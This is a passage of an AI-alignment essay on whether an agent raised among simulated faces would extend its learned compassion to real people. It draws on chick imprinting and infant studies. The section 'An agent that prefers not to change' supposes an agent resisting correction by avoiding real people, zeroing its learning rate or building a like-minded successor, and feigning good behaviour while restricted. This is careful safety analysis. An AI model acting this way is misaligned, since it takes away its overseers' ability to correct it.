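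People face the same temptation. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that, in theory, we should go out of our way to see minds in anything that would seem happy, so that we could share its joy. He struggles to think of examples, and points out that people don't watch films whose characters are happy and successful from start to finish. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a casual observation about humans, who may have limits on this tendency that a programmer would forget to copy.

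An agent could also sincerely but wrongly believe that its dolls were suffering, and might then give them resources that people needed. Byrnes's real-life example of such a mistake is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, in Byrnes's opinion without good reason.

### Chicks with a face on a screen

*Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* (2015) describes the closest animal experiment to growing up among rendered faces. Chicks spent their first week in chambers whose only object was a single virtual human face. In the second week, an automated test let them choose between that face and unfamiliar ones. They could tell it from most of the others, and were sensitive to changes in age and gender and to whether the face was upside down.

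A rendered face is therefore enough for a newborn visual system to form an accurate representation of one individual. But the chicks never met a live version of the face, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have recognised one. Their precision might even have made recognition harder, because a chick that notices a change of age may also notice that a real face has depth and skin, and treat it as a stranger.

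Experiments with virtual objects give some idea of how good the rendering has to be. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, chicks saw only three images of one object, each rotated 15 degrees further than the last. Many of them could still recognise it from new angles, so a simulated world does not need much variety for this kind of recognition to develop.

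The style of drawing matters more. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) compared chicks raised with a shaded, solid-looking object and chicks raised with a line drawing of it. In the first experiment, all 11 chicks in the shaded group recognised their object across changes of view. Only 4 of the 12 in the line-drawing group did better than chance, and those 4 did much worse than the shaded group, although each had spent over 100 hours with the drawing. The line-drawing group saw line drawings in the tests too, so most had failed to learn to recognise the object even without a change of style. The failure also depended partly on the object, since chicks raised with a drawing of one of the two shapes beat chance as a group.

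Wood and Wood also cite earlier work in which chicks failed to learn to recognize objects accurately when the objects moved too fast or too jerkily. A simulated face that jumps from neutral to sad between two frames might cause similar trouble, even if every frame triggers the face detector.

Artificial agents may generalise less well than chicks. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) reports that when chicks and machines were raised in the same virtual surroundings, 87% of the chicks learned to recognise an object from new views, compared with 5% of the machines. In a later paper, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, networks given similarly sparse visual experience did generalise to new views. The gap seems to depend on how the machine learns, so an experimenter can't assume that an agent will generalise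 just because chicks did.

### Live people, recordings and avatars

Human experiments more often compare a live partner with a recorded one. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) had Mandarin speakers read to and play with American nine-month-olds in 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. Afterwards, these infants could tell two Mandarin speech sounds apart better than infants who had attended similar sessions in English. Infants who watched or heard recordings of the same speakers showed no such learning.

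Toddlers may be able to learn from a person on a screen if that person responds to them. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from someone in the room and from someone on a live video call, but not from a recording of a call with another child. This suggests that a simulated partner could teach an agent through a screen if it responded to the agent.

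Bodily arousal follows a similar pattern. Jari Hietanen and colleagues (2008) measured skin conductance, which rises when a person becomes aroused and sweats slightly. A live person's direct gaze raised it more than an averted gaze did, but photographs produced no such difference. Jonne Hietanen and colleagues (2020) found the effect in live meetings and video calls, but not in recorded video. Aki Myllyneva and Jari Hietanen (2015) tested only live encounters, and found the effect only when participants believed the other person could see them.

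These results don't fit well with a simple eye-contact detector, because if arousal depended only on the pattern of the eyes, a photograph should have produced it. But adults may have learned that photographs can't see, and this knowledge may suppress an innate response. A newborn agent has no such knowledge, so it might respond to every portrait until it learned this too.

Helena Kiilavuori and colleagues (2021) found that eye contact with a humanoid robot in the same room raised skin conductance, though less than eye contact with a person did. Virtual people can also change how someone reacts to real ones. Page Anderson and colleagues (2013) treated people with social anxiety by having them speak to virtual audiences. The treated group became less afraid of public speaking than people on a waiting list, and the improvement lasted at least a year.

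This is the most encouraging evidence for transfer, but those patients had known real people all their lives, and that experience gave the virtual audience its meaning. An agent raised in simulation would have to carry its responses from simulated people to real ones. *Automated Analysis of Behavioural Variability and Filial Imprinting of Chicks* (2015) comes somewhat closer, since its chicks imprinted on a mobile robot and then lived in groups of six for 20 days. However, it was designed to measure differences between individuals, and the chicks varied in how well they imprinted.

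Making a simulated face more realistic can make it less appealing. Shawn Steckenfinger and Asif Ghazanfar (2009) found that five macaques looked longer at real monkey faces, and at crude computer-drawn ones, than at nearly realistic ones. David Lewkowicz and Ghazanfar (2012) reported signs of a similar reaction in human infants at about 12 months but not earlier, which suggests that the reaction depends on experience with real faces. An agent that grew up among rendered faces might find real ones slightly wrong. Simulated faces can avoid this reaction, at least in monkeys. Ramona Siebert and colleagues (2020) built an animated monkey head with detailed fur and skin, and macaques reacted to it much as they do to real monkeys.

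### Could real people correct the mistake later?

One reason for hope is that the agent will keep learning. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to update its desires throughout its life, as adults do. Someone who finds an activity entirely miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten times. He suggests that, as a first approximation, programmers should mostly forget about the childhood environment, because the agent will settle into whatever suits its innate drives in the real world.

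In the outline example, correction is quick. Each real person has a face but no outline, and the detector fires, so *g* = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 for faces, the weight on the face rises from 0.25 to 0.74 after 10 encounters and to 0.91 after 20.

Learned compassion can also extend to beings with nothing like a human face. Byrnes imagines someone who could press a button to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a cup of bubble tea, and who refuses although nobody would ever know. The aliens have no human faces or voices, yet the person finds the thought of their suffering unpleasant. If compassion can spread that far, it might spread from rendered people to real ones. A reader of the essay objects that throughout history people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer without being troubled, which suggests that seeing a real face doesn't guarantee compassion either.

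Evidence from animals is mixed on whether later experience can correct the effects of early experience. Johan Bolhuis and Elsa Trooster (1988) found that chicks raised first with a red box could come to prefer a stuffed junglefowl after living with it, while a first attachment to the junglefowl was harder to reverse. A programmer would want preferences to shift in that direction, from the artificial to the natural. But when Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches, the males still preferred Bengalese females years later, even after breeding with their own species. The face-deprived macaques recovered only partly.

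Correction also requires the innate detector to respond to real people. In Byrnes's account, the predictor for people learns only when the senses pick up something that matches the innate cues, which is why people don't unlearn their concern for friends who are far away. If a programmer tuned the detector to cartoon faces and it missed real ones, the predictor would get no correction, however many people the agent met.

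False alarms would be even harder to correct. In Byrnes's account, taken literally, the predictor learns only while the detector is firing, so it never receives an example labelled "not a person" and isn't taught that a doll is not a person. Byrnes says his account is simplified, and a programmer would have to add such examples. He describes a related problem with fear, which the writer Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. If the idea of a spider is enough to cause alarm, the brain gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless, and thousands of encounters may not reduce the fear.

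### An agent that prefers not to change

Even a working correction might come too late. If the 20 encounters last a minute each, an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person would experience them as about two weeks, during which it could make plans and take irreversible steps. Byrnes expects AGIs to take irreversible actions quickly, so he thinks their childhood matters after all.

The agent might also resist correction. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent devoted to its simulated companions could similarly avoid real people if it foresaw that meeting them would change what it wanted. Unlike people, it might also be able to set its own learning rate to zero or build a successor with the same desires.

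The argument that it would starts from goals about the future. Someone leading a long disarmament campaign would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome the ways age changes them.

A milder version of the problem requires no foresight. According to *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, a bird that has had some experience with an object stays close to it and actively avoids new ones, so it rarely gets the experience that might change its preference. An agent attached to rendered faces could get stuck in the same way by avoiding real ones.

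Any choice of how long the agent keeps learning has drawbacks. If learning continues, real people can correct the agent's mistakes, but the agent can also learn to exploit the detector's errors. If learning stops, the agent keeps what it learned in the simulation, including the quirks. Some kinds of attachment may require learning to stop. This was probably true of the artificial fish, and *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) reports it for curious agents that imprinted on a single object. Byrnes offers no solution, though he thinks it may help to block some updates and allow others.

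### Design choices that might help

Varying how characters are rendered addresses the outline problem. If one simulated character in ten has no outline, the only weights that predict every encounter correctly are 1 for the face and 0 for the outline. Josh Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Erroll Wood and colleagues (2021) trained networks on synthetic faces with widely varied features, hair, clothing and lighting, and the networks located the parts of real faces about as accurately as networks trained on photographs. Both teams gave their networks correct labels, so their results support the transfer of perception but don't show whether motives would transfer too.

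Adding a little real material to the training may help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small percentage of training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. Similarly, a programmer could mix some video of real people into a mostly simulated childhood, although nobody seems to have tried this with a social instinct.

Tests should use faces, voices and at least one rendering style that the agent has never encountered. The gridworld agents that followed a pointing peer to boxes but not to doors show why good results on familiar material aren't enough. The final test set should be photographs and recordings of real people. For each one, the experimenter should record separately whether the detector fired, what the predictors output and what the agent did, because a detector that misses real faces needs a different fix from a predictor that has learned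 the wrong cue.

Before building an agent, the programmer can check the detector by searching for the pictures that activate it most, as Ponce and colleagues did with neurons. If the strongest is a pair of black discs on a white plate, an agent may eventually discover that such discs activate the detector. The search can miss things, but it is easier to run on code than on a monkey's neurons, because the program can read the detector's output directly and try millions of pictures.

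Training could also include dolls, portraits and recordings as examples of things that look like people but don't respond. The experiments with video calls suggest that responsiveness is a useful second check, at least for toddlers and adults. An agent could still get around this check if it could build a doll that answers.

The agent could first meet real people while it runs at human speed, has little power to act and can't alter its own learning. This would allow time for correction to work, and the programmers could compare the predictors before and after each meeting. The proposal rests mainly on Byrnes's argument about irreversible actions and on the chicks that switched from a box to a junglefowl. It also assumes that the agent doesn't behave well merely because it knows the restrictions are temporary.
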